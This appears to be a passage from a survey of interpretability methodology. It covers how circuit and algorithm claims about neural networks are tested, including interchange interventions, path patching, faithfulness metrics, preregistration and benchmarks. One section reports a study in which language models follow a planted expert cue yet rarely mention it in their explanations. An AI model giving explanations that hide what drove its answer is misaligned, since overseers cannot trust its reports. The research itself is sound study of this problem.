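*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai and colleagues, extended the clock algorithm to other groups. Each element of a group can be represented by a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations. On this account, the network represents its inputs as matrices and in effect multiplies them.

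*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander and colleagues, studied the same task and found a different algorithm, based on cosets. A coset is a block of elements that share some property, such as all 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place. In their account, the network tracks which cosets its inputs belong to and uses them to narrow down the answer. They supported this account with ablations and interchange interventions, so causal experiments alone did not end the disagreement.

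Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. For S5, the network learns five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the matrix for each rearrangement shuffles these vectors among themselves. The network therefore contains the matrices of the first account, and the blocks of the second account follow from them. What a neuron receives from one input depends only on which of the five vectors takes a given place, so it has at most five possible values, each shared by a block of 24 rearrangements.

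Their account also explains how the network picks the right answer. To test a candidate z for the combination of x and y, the circuit in effect undoes x and y and looks at what is left over. If z is right, nothing is left over and the five vectors stay where they are. Otherwise some of them move. The circuit measures each vector's height along a fixed direction, and for the five vectors of S5 its formula simplifies, up to scale, to

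score of z = constant − 5/4 × total height gained by the vectors that move up

The right answer has no penalty. If the five heights are all different, every wrong answer has a penalty, because rearranging the vectors always moves at least one of them up.

To compare the three explanations, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned them into proofs about the network's accuracy. Anyone can find the accuracy on S5 without understanding the network by trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so a good explanation should provide a shortcut. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates how far ahead the right answer is in that network, and calculates the most the real network could differ from it. Where the lead is too large for that difference to overturn, the real network must be right. Because the proof accounts for the difference, an incorrect explanation can only weaken the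 guarantee and cannot make it false.

With the new explanation, the program ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the S5 networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, but it does not show that the earlier two were false, and it keeps much of both. The explanation is less certain for the other 55% of the networks, because they may contain something it omits or the proof method may be too crude for them.

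### Any algorithm can fit any network

To run an interchange intervention, researchers need to know where the network represents each variable. In a trained network, a variable is often spread across many neurons, so they have to search for it. Distributed alignment search, described earlier, rotates a layer's activity into new coordinates, swaps the values of some of them, and rotates the result back. The rotation is linear, but the theory of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

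Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the method can show almost anything. If the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
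- some state of every layer leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, because a layer's activity identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, calculate the algorithm's variable from it, and store the result in one of the new coordinates. After a swap, the map can convert the coordinates back into whatever activity makes the network give the answer that the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

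Sutter and colleagues showed that ordinary training can find such maps. They tested a simple algorithm for the name task on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

In practice, the algorithm that stores the first object itself stayed near 50% on the shapes task with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think this reflects the limited capacity of the maps they trained. On the name task, a map trained with one set of names failed on names it had not seen. Researchers can use such failures to detect an empty result, and can use a network with random weights as a control.

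Restricting the search to linear maps also helps. In the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would expect if the maps were finding something the model had learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they may also supply part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear results but say they cannot justify this formally. They recommend using linear maps if there is reason to think the model stores the variable linearly, and otherwise comparing each map's accuracy with its complexity.

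### Checking every step

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final answers. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) proposes checking the intermediate steps as well. The researcher divides the network and the stated algorithm into the same number of steps. One function translates the network's activity into the algorithm's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activity. The algorithm must satisfy four axioms at every step.

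| Axiom | What the researcher runs | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The algorithm from the start up to this step | The network's activity after this step, translated into symbols |
| Component equivalence | This step of the algorithm, starting from the network's translated activity | The network's activity after this step, translated into symbols |
| Prefix replaceability | The algorithm up to this step, then the rest of the network | The network's normal output |
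| Component replaceability | This step of the algorithm inside the network | The network's normal output |

Each axiom allows mismatches on a small share of inputs, ε, which the researcher estimates from test data. The prefix axioms are needed because small errors in separate steps can add up when the steps run in sequence.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer that classifies logical formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "A or not B", and up to five variables. It is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The transformer is right 99.76% of the time. In their account, the first layer collects the two parts of each clause. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula against the 32 possible assignments, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons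 is strongly active.

There are two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, each neuron has a list of assignments and becomes active if any of them satisfies the formula. The complicated one uses a decision tree for each neuron, which also allows for assignments that reduce the neuron's activity. The table shows upper confidence limits for ε.

| Mismatch | Simple lists | Decision trees |
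|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 34 neurons predicted wrongly | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer changed by the replacement | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple lists describe the neurons less accurately but preserve the network's answers better. A likely reason is that the lists are close to a correct method for the task, and the network is nearly always correct. So a researcher who compared only final answers would have preferred the worse description of the neurons.

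The axioms leave researchers a good deal of freedom in choosing the translations. To turn an "active" symbol back into neural activity, Palumbo and colleagues set the neuron to 2, although their threshold for counting it as active was 0.5. Without this amplification, the replacement changed 24.9% of answers with the decision trees and 13.5% with the lists. The axioms also don't limit how complicated a translation can be, so the objection from Sutter and colleagues applies to them too. A translation that solved the task itself could make a false algorithm pass. This is less of a worry for the logic network because its translations were fairly simple.

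The value of ε also depends on how a match is defined. Palumbo and colleagues checked the modular-addition algorithm and found no mismatches in their test data, which put ε below 0.000335. For the step that calculates the sines and cosines of w(a + b), they counted two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything that followed. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, ε was 1, the worst possible result. The algorithm therefore predicts what this step contributes to the answer, but not the exact values the network computes.

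### Components without a short description

Some components may not follow any rule short enough to be useful. The neurons in the logic network are a small-scale example, since even the decision trees were wrong about at least one neuron for up to 18.2% of formulas.

Copy suppression has a similar problem. The head often suppresses a related word more than the attended word itself, such as "prison" when the text contains "prisons". McDougall and colleagues therefore think the rule should cover related words too. When they added these words to the strict test and fitted two adjustments to the head's attention for every token in the vocabulary, the share of the head's effect recovered rose from 25% to 61%. But two adjustments for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens make about 100,000 fitted numbers, slightly more than the 98,304 in the two weight matrices that compute the head's attention.

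A researcher can always make a rule more accurate by adding exceptions, but eventually it is as long as the weights it was meant to explain and no longer explains them. A report of how much of a component's behaviour a rule captures should therefore also give the rule's length, including any fitted numbers. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues score an explanation higher if it gives a stronger guarantee or a shorter proof. They applied this measure to networks with a single hidden layer, where they could still try every input and compare each guarantee with the true accuracy.

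## Predicting cases not used to form the claim

Adding exceptions or adjusting numbers can always make a rule fit known examples better, so a close fit to the examples that suggested the rule is weak evidence for it. The evidence is stronger if the rule also predicts results that were not used to form it.

Philosophers distinguish prediction from the weaker case, accommodation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the terms, a theory accommodates results that scientists had already verified when they constructed it, and predicts results that they had not. Hitchcock and Sober's *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* explains the difference through overfitting. A theory built around known data may fit lasting patterns but also accidents that will not recur.

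Interpretability researchers run this risk whenever they screen many components. Suppose someone measures the effects of 1,000 heads, none of which matters, and noise gives each measurement a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. The largest measured effect will typically be about 0.32 logits, which looks like a real effect. It will still be 0.32 if the researcher tests that head again on the same prompts, but it will average zero on new ones. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping. Huang avoided it by using half of the copying examples to choose heads and the other half to measure them.

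### Four things to hold out

New examples of the same kind are only one of the things a researcher can hold out.

| Held out | Rival explanation it can exclude | Rival explanation that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of the same kind | The claim fits accidents of particular examples | The claim depends on something all these inputs share |
| Inputs of a new kind | The claim depends on a regularity of the original inputs | Another mechanism would give the same outputs |
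| Newly trained models | The finding is an accident of one training run | The component accompanies the behaviour without producing it |
| Interventions not yet tried | Another mechanism fits all the earlier results | Another mechanism would differ only under some further intervention |

Suppose a researcher studies a head on sequences of random tokens and concludes that it performs induction. Testing the head on more random sequences would show whether the result was luck. Testing it on code or prose would show whether it does the same thing when the text has grammar and meaning. Training the model again from a different random start would show whether such heads appear regularly. If none appeared in the new model, that would count against a general claim about models of this type, but not against the claim about the original head.

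New inputs alone can't distinguish mechanisms that always give the same answers, such as the two algorithms for the four shapes, but a new intervention can. Quirke's transfer experiments also tested predictions about an untried intervention, and the predictions failed for heads that had passed the repair test.

Correct predictions on new inputs may be weak evidence about what an intervention will do. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied cases in which a model doing multi-step mathematics writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest of the calculation correctly. They used 1,000 cases to choose layers, find a direction in the residual stream that represents the sign, and set the thresholds for success. They then tested their predictions on 2,253 new cases in five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. Of the 29 checks they registered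 in advance, 23 passed.

In all five models, the wrong sign mostly formed in the last quarter of the layers. Agarwal and colleagues then subtracted the sign direction to see whether the model would write the other sign. In Llama-3.3-70B, this flipped 13 of 14 held-out errors in which the model had wrongly written a minus during integration by parts. Across the ten combinations of model and task, the share of errors flipped ranged from 4% to 93%. Errors flipped least often in Phi-4, although the location of its decision was as clear as in any other model. About 15 of its layers contributed to the sign, and the sign it wrote typically led the alternative by 17.8 logits. Testing the location on more problems would not have revealed this difference.

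### Predictions about newly trained networks

Agarwal and colleagues preregistered their checks, recording their predictions and the standard for success before they saw the test results. Preregistration prevents a researcher from adjusting a claim to fit the results and then presenting it as a prediction.

Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, applied preregistration to a whole population of networks. These were Elman networks, small recurrent networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, the network updates a list of numbers called its hidden state:

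new state = tanh(W × old state + vector for the current symbol)

Here W is a matrix of weights, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The proposed mechanism involved hidden-state dimensions that do not vary with the input.

Bugaud fixed a test for the mechanism before generating the evaluation data, then used it to make predictions about 300 new networks. The test's AUROC was 0.97. AUROC is the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the threshold registered in advance, 97.8% of the networks the test picked out were true positives, and the test found 92.0% of all positives.

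Bugaud also reported that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. Readers need this number to judge the successes. If 15 false hypotheses each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 54%, and it could look convincing if the failures went unreported.

Bugaud then changed weights that the proposed mechanism depends on, with controls for other effects of the change, and broke the behaviour in all 393 cases. Finally, with all settings frozen, the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Together, these results make it unlikely that the mechanism was an accident of a few training runs or that it merely tends to accompany the behaviour.

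They don't show that large language models contain the same mechanism. Most language models are transformers, which have no single hidden state that they update symbol by symbol. Researchers also usually can't train 300 copies of a large model to test a prediction.

Related work suggests that findings of this kind may not extend even to all small recurrent networks. In *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, Bugaud studied a way to guarantee that a network stays accurate on longer sequences than it saw in training. The guarantee is possible only for tasks where the network can reach a "yes" that no later symbol can reverse. This includes "Has an A appeared?" but not "Has A appeared an even number of times?" *Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation* reports that a similar guarantee worked for only 1 of 20 GRUs and none of 20 LSTMs, which are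 both more elaborate types of recurrent network.

Researchers have a few opportunities to test new training runs of language models. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, compared ten runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random starting point. On the name task, all ten were 91% to 99% accurate. He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when patched in from another prompt, gave that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five heads.

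A claim that one head carries the answer would therefore be true of only two of these ten models, although all ten perform the task well. It might also stop being true of a given model as training continues. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% while the share of prompts on which the best single head could carry the answer fell from 93% to 29%.

### Controls that could defeat a favourable result

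A successful prediction is weak evidence for a claim if the prediction would probably have succeeded even if the claim were false. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) therefore pairs each favourable result with a control designed to test whether something else could have produced it.

Eftekharizadeh studied whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In their explanations, two of those models mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time and the third 6.4% of the time. But a model could use the cue while writing its explanation without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models.

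| Favourable result | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the cue's effect on the explanation | They matter for producing any text | Components of similar type, depth and general importance |
| Activity copied from the answering run changes the explanation | Any foreign activity would change it | Activity from a run with a different cue |
| A direction in the explanation run predicts which option the cue named | The information is present but unused | A direction fitted to scrambled cue labels |

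The donor comparison, which copies activity from runs with different cues, shows why these controls matter. Suppose the cue named option A, and the model is now explaining why it chose A. Eftekharizadeh copied activity into this explanation run and measured how far the next-word prediction moved towards what it would have been if the cue had named B. A score of 0 means the prediction did not move, and 1 means it moved as far as it would if the cue were changed. If the copied activity carries the cue's identity, activity from a run with cue B should score well above activity from a run with cue A.

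In the first version of the experiment, the donor with the true cue, A, scored 0.194. By itself, this could look like evidence that information from the answering run influences the explanation. But the donor with the different cue, B, scored 0.189. The two scores divide into a generic part and a part that depends on the cue:

generic part = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 = 0.1915

cue-specific part = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 = −0.0025

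Nearly all of the effect was the same whichever cue the donor carried. Eftekharizadeh traced the effect to an alignment mistake, which had placed activity from the cue's words at the positions of other words. With the alignment corrected, the difference between donors was −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to 0.022). The interval for the part that didn't depend on the cue also included zero, so little of the original effect remained. This development experiment used 40 questions and does not rule out a cue-specific effect of a few percent.

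In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction fitted to the cue predicted the internal differences between cues very well on new questions (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Erasing that direction changed the explanation run more than erasing a random direction with similar geometry did. However, erasing a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect did not depend on having the right labels. Comparing against the random direction alone would not have shown this.

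Eftekharizadeh also used separate questions to develop the methods, settle the remaining choices and run the final test. On the selection questions, erasing the cue direction in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of 0.0018, and the interval excluded zero. On the test questions, the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

The same model did pass a test that switched the direction's value to the value for another cue. But that switch changed the activity about three times as much as the scrambled control and twelve times as much as the random one, so its larger effect may reflect the size of the edit. Eftekharizadeh does not conclude that the cue has no effect on explanations. The experiments tested only some of the routes by which it could affect them.

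### How many trials a claim needs

Even with a good control, a researcher has to decide how much data is enough. He and colleagues derive a minimum for any experiment that can establish a claim with a chosen error rate, α:

average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

D* is the average information each trial gives for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If the permitted experiments cannot distinguish the two, D* is zero and no amount of data will establish the claim. For example, input–output tests cannot establish a claim that is true of only one of two networks with identical outputs.

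Suppose the claim is that a particular set of heads carries the answer on more than 90% of prompts. Each trial either succeeds or fails, and the closest false case is a success rate of exactly 90%. If the true rate is p, then

D* = p × ln(p / 0.9) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.1)

The table gives the minimum for a 5% error rate.

| True success rate | Information per trial | Minimum average number of trials |
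|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0167 | about 180 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | about 5,200 |
| 90.5% | 0.00014 | about 21,000 |

When the true success rate is near the threshold in the claim, halving the gap between them multiplies the number of prompts needed to test the claim by about four. Researchers often estimate the success rate on a fixed batch of prompts, which can mislead them when the gap is small. In six GPT-2 models, He and colleagues tested false claims that missed the threshold by half a percentage point. Estimates from 100 prompts wrongly supported these claims 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 did so 16% of the time.

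He and colleagues instead kept testing new prompts until the evidence was strong enough, using a stopping rule that limits the chance of a false claim to 5%. They tried this on seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before the final tests, they registered each claim and, based on a pilot study, a predicted range for the number of interventions it would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each, and 89% of these numbers fell within the predicted range.

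The number of interventions needed also depends on the kind of claim. A researcher can show that some pair of heads is enough by finding one that works, but showing that no pair is enough requires ruling out every pair, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions in these models.

Most of these certificates show that some set of a given number of heads can carry the answer on prompts of the tested kind. Running more trials would not show what the heads compute.

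### Accurate predictions without the right mechanism

A description can predict new examples well and still omit something essential. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets in sequences such as "([])[]", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The attention head in the second layer finds the bracket that needs closing by comparing vectors computed at each position. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors and checked whether the model still made the same predictions.

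With only four dimensions left, the simplified model agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for new sequences whose arrangements of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. This was a successful test on held-out inputs of the same kind. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified model often gave different answers. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed.

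Another simplification failed in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to the position with the highest attention weight. This hardly changed the model's predictions on new arrangements, but the simplified model did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. A researcher who relied on it would have overestimated the original model's accuracy on those deeper sequences. A simplification that matches the model on one kind of new input may therefore not match it on another.

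They found a similar problem in small models trained to complete Java code. They simplified one head that resembled an induction head, then looked at repeated words that the original model had predicted correctly. The model with the simplified head made the same prediction for 75% of these words in Java, but only 61% in programming languages it had not seen. They did not test large language models, and some of the gaps might shrink if researchers used more varied data to choose the simplification.

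Claims about internal variables can also help predict when a model will be right on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), features that did better on interchange interventions generally also predicted correctness better. But some features in early layers had strong causal effects and still predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it then answers correctly. Such a feature may still be part of the mechanism, so its failure to predict correctness does not refute a claim about its role.

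Successful prediction may not require a learned mechanism. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A separate language model wrote a short explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in a text. A high score means the explanation predicts the feature's activity.

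In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The gap between them was wider in smaller models. Replacing each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared brought scores close to chance, so the scoring method did not give high scores to everything.

Explanations of features in random networks may be accurate. Even random weights preserve some of the text's structure, so a feature might be active whenever a particular word appears. But the network has learned nothing, so predicting that feature's activity does not identify a learned computation. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat such prediction scores as evidence of association, not of a causal role.

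Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In random models, features generally stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

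## Composition: whether the parts work together as claimed

A description of one component can predict new cases well without showing that the rest of the network uses that component's output. Most mechanisms involve several components, and a claim about one is better supported if researchers can show that another depends on exactly what the first produces. Hu and colleagues suggest that once several components have candidate roles, researchers work out what each must receive from the others, then disturb particular inputs, outputs or connections and check whether the quantities in between change as predicted.

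### The two-head induction circuit

An attention head uses the residual stream to compute a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value vector at every position so far. It attends most to the positions whose keys match the query, and outputs a mix of the values there. An earlier head can therefore affect where a later head attends by changing the later head's query or keys, or affect what it copies from those positions by changing its values.

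The induction circuit depends on the keys. When the model has read A B C A B, the circuit works as follows:

1. At the position of C, the previous-token head attends to B and writes into the residual stream that the token before C was B.
2. At the last position, the induction head's query looks for a position whose previous token was B.
3. The key at C contains what the first head wrote there, so it matches, and the induction head attends to C.
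4. The value at C carries the identity of C, and the induction head's output raises the logit for C.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call the third step prefix matching and the fourth copying. They define an induction head as any head that does both on repeated sequences of random tokens. This definition covers only the second head's behaviour, so that head's dependence on a previous-token head needs a separate test. One piece of evidence for this dependence is that the same group had found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones, where no earlier head could have marked C.

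Suppose the match gives C an attention score of 6 and the other four positions score 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so C gets about 99% of the attention. Without the first head's mark, all five positions score 0 and get 20% each. If full attention to a token adds 2 to its logit, the induction head's contribution to C's logit falls from 1.98 to 0.4. The head now adds 0.8 to the logits of both A and B, which each occur twice, so it still copies, but mostly the wrong tokens.

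Cutting the link between the heads should therefore have different effects from removing either head.

| Intervention | Induction head | Other components that use the previous-token head | Logit for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the previous-token head | Attends to the wrong places | Affected | Falls |
| Remove the induction head | Gone | Unaffected | Falls |
| Cut the link between them | Attends to the wrong places | Unaffected | Falls |

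If the two heads instead raised the logit for C independently, removing either would still lower it, but cutting the link between them would change nothing. So only cutting the link tests whether one head uses the other's output.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to intervene on a single connection. It takes an original prompt, an altered prompt, a sending head and a receiver, such as the keys of a later head.

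1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activity.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the altered prompt. Hold every other head at its original output.
3. Record what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the original prompt once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver only, and let everything after it respond.

Any change in the answer must have passed from the sender to the receiver without going through another head. It may have gone through an MLP, because Wang and colleagues recalculate the MLPs in the second step and still call such a path direct.

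Wang and colleagues used this method to look for heads that affect the keys of GPT-2 small's induction heads at the position where a previous-token head should have had its effect. Two heads had a marked effect. Both attend mainly to the previous token, and on random text they did so more than any other head in the model. Wang and colleagues also tested for effects on the induction heads' queries and found no significant effect. The proposed mechanism predicts both results.

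### The indirect-object circuit

The induction heads in this experiment belong to a larger circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed to explain how GPT-2 small does the name task. In their account, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by finding the names, ruling out the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. They worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find the heads that affect the answer, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

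| Group | Heads | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Mark the token after the first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find that mark and signal where the first "John" was |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal where it was |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
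| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over copying if the name movers fail |

On repeated sequences, the induction heads raise the logit of the token that followed the current token last time, but in this circuit their output gives later heads the position where a name first occurred. A head's contribution therefore depends partly on which components read its output, and a test on random sequences would not have revealed this second use.

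Wang and colleagues also tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. It might be the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate these two signals, the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which one or both signals were different. The table shows the average logit for "Mary" minus that for "John".

| Name signal | Position signal intact | Position signal reversed |
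|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, and position matters more. With both reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". A simple sum describes all six results with an average error of 7% of the original lead:

lead ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0.

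If the position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads, altering it there should have nearly the same effect as altering the S-inhibition heads. It lowered the lead by at least 88% as much. As a control, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from prompts with different names in the same positions, and the effect was less than 8% as large. This is much better evidence of composition than a list of heads whose removal hurts performance, because it identifies what one group of heads passes to another.

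If the model excludes whichever name is repeated, as the account claims, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, this happened 0.4% of the time. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

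The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which ran normally in all these experiments. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones eliminated the behaviour, so the 26 heads are not enough by themselves.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of a whole circuit. F(C) is the average lead of the right name when only the heads in circuit C work normally and the rest are mean-ablated. F(M) is the same average for the whole model M.

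- Faithfulness: the circuit should perform about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: the two should still match after losing the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
- Minimality: every head v should matter in some condition. For some set K, |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| should be large.

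Completeness is needed because of redundancy. Suppose a model has two identical pathways, and either one alone gives a lead of 3. A circuit that contains only the first pathway is perfectly faithful, since the circuit and the model both have a lead of 3. If a researcher removes that pathway from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's lead falls to 0 while the model's stays at 3, which shows that the circuit is missing a pathway. Minimality also has to allow for redundancy, because in a circuit with both pathways, removing a head from one has no effect until the researcher has removed the other.

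The lead was 3.56 in GPT-2 small and 0.46 lower in the circuit, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. Every head passed the minimality test, though the weakest changed the lead by only about 1%. A full completeness test would require testing 2²⁶ sets, about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

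The account of how the parts work together is therefore incomplete by the paper's own standard. Testing faithfulness alone would not have shown this. The lead of a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads differed from the model's by only 0.1, less than the full circuit's did, but testing the smaller circuit with even random sets was enough to show that it was incomplete.

### Causal scrubbing

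Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a stricter test than keeping a head intact because it also tests why the head matters. The researcher first states which features of the input each part of the circuit depends on. The researcher then replaces any activity that is irrelevant under this hypothesis with activity from random inputs, and replaces the rest with activity from other inputs that share the stated features. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not drop when all of these replacements are made together.

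In the induction circuit, for example, the previous-token head's mark at C should depend only on the token before C, which is B. Replacing the mark with the same head's output from an unrelated text, at a position that also follows B, should therefore preserve the behaviour. If the behaviour breaks, the mark must carry something else that the induction head uses. An ordinary faithfulness test would not detect this, because it leaves the head's whole output in place.

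The replacements can also differ between paths, so a head's keys can come from one text and its values from another. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that this requires treating every path from input to output separately, and that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a path can go through one head or none in each layer, which already gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths. They consider the method rigorous but often impractical. Passing the test also means little if the hypothesis is vague. If someone claims that every part depends on the whole input, nothing has to be replaced, so the test cannot fail.

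### Scores that depend on the method

Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test on the indirect-object circuit with small changes in method. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads, but their test kept or ablated whole heads at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, scores were much higher. Scores were lower when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and also when they ignored token positions. Overall, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific connections and positions, had a median well above 100%, which means the circuit typically gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did.

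The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after they are turned into percentages. If the model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both average 2.5, which gives a score of 100%. But the prompts score 75% and 200% separately, which average to 137.5%. On the real circuit, too, averaging the percentages gave a much higher score, and some prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. The average can therefore look good even when the circuit matches the model poorly on many individual prompts.

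Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly determines what the circuit is supposed to explain, so these differences need not mean that one of the ablations is faulty. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out.

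Earlier researchers had judged three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods used or approximated resample ablation, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues judged the methods against the resample-ablation circuit, all three recovered it perfectly. So a set of prompts may have no single correct circuit until someone specifies the ablation.

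### Benchmarks for finding circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, separate two goals that researchers had often measured with one score. They define

faithfulness = (lead in circuit − lead with everything ablated) / (lead in model − lead with everything ablated)

A higher score is better when the goal is to find components that help with the task, but the ideal score is 1 when the goal is to explain the model. A circuit that scores 1.3 explains the model less well because it has probably left out components that reduce the model's performance, such as the negative name movers. Mueller and colleagues measure both at ten circuit sizes, so that the result does not depend on where the circuit's boundary is drawn.

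The table gives results for the second goal on the name task. The last column comes from a model trained to contain a known circuit. In that column, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, without running every patch.

| Method | Distance from GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Distance from Qwen-2.5 0.5B (0 is best) | Recovery of known circuit |
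|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

Surprisingly, patching each connection sometimes did far worse than estimating its effect with gradients. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for patching, which is slow. They also point out that assessing connections one at a time, as both methods do, may not predict what happens when many are ablated together.

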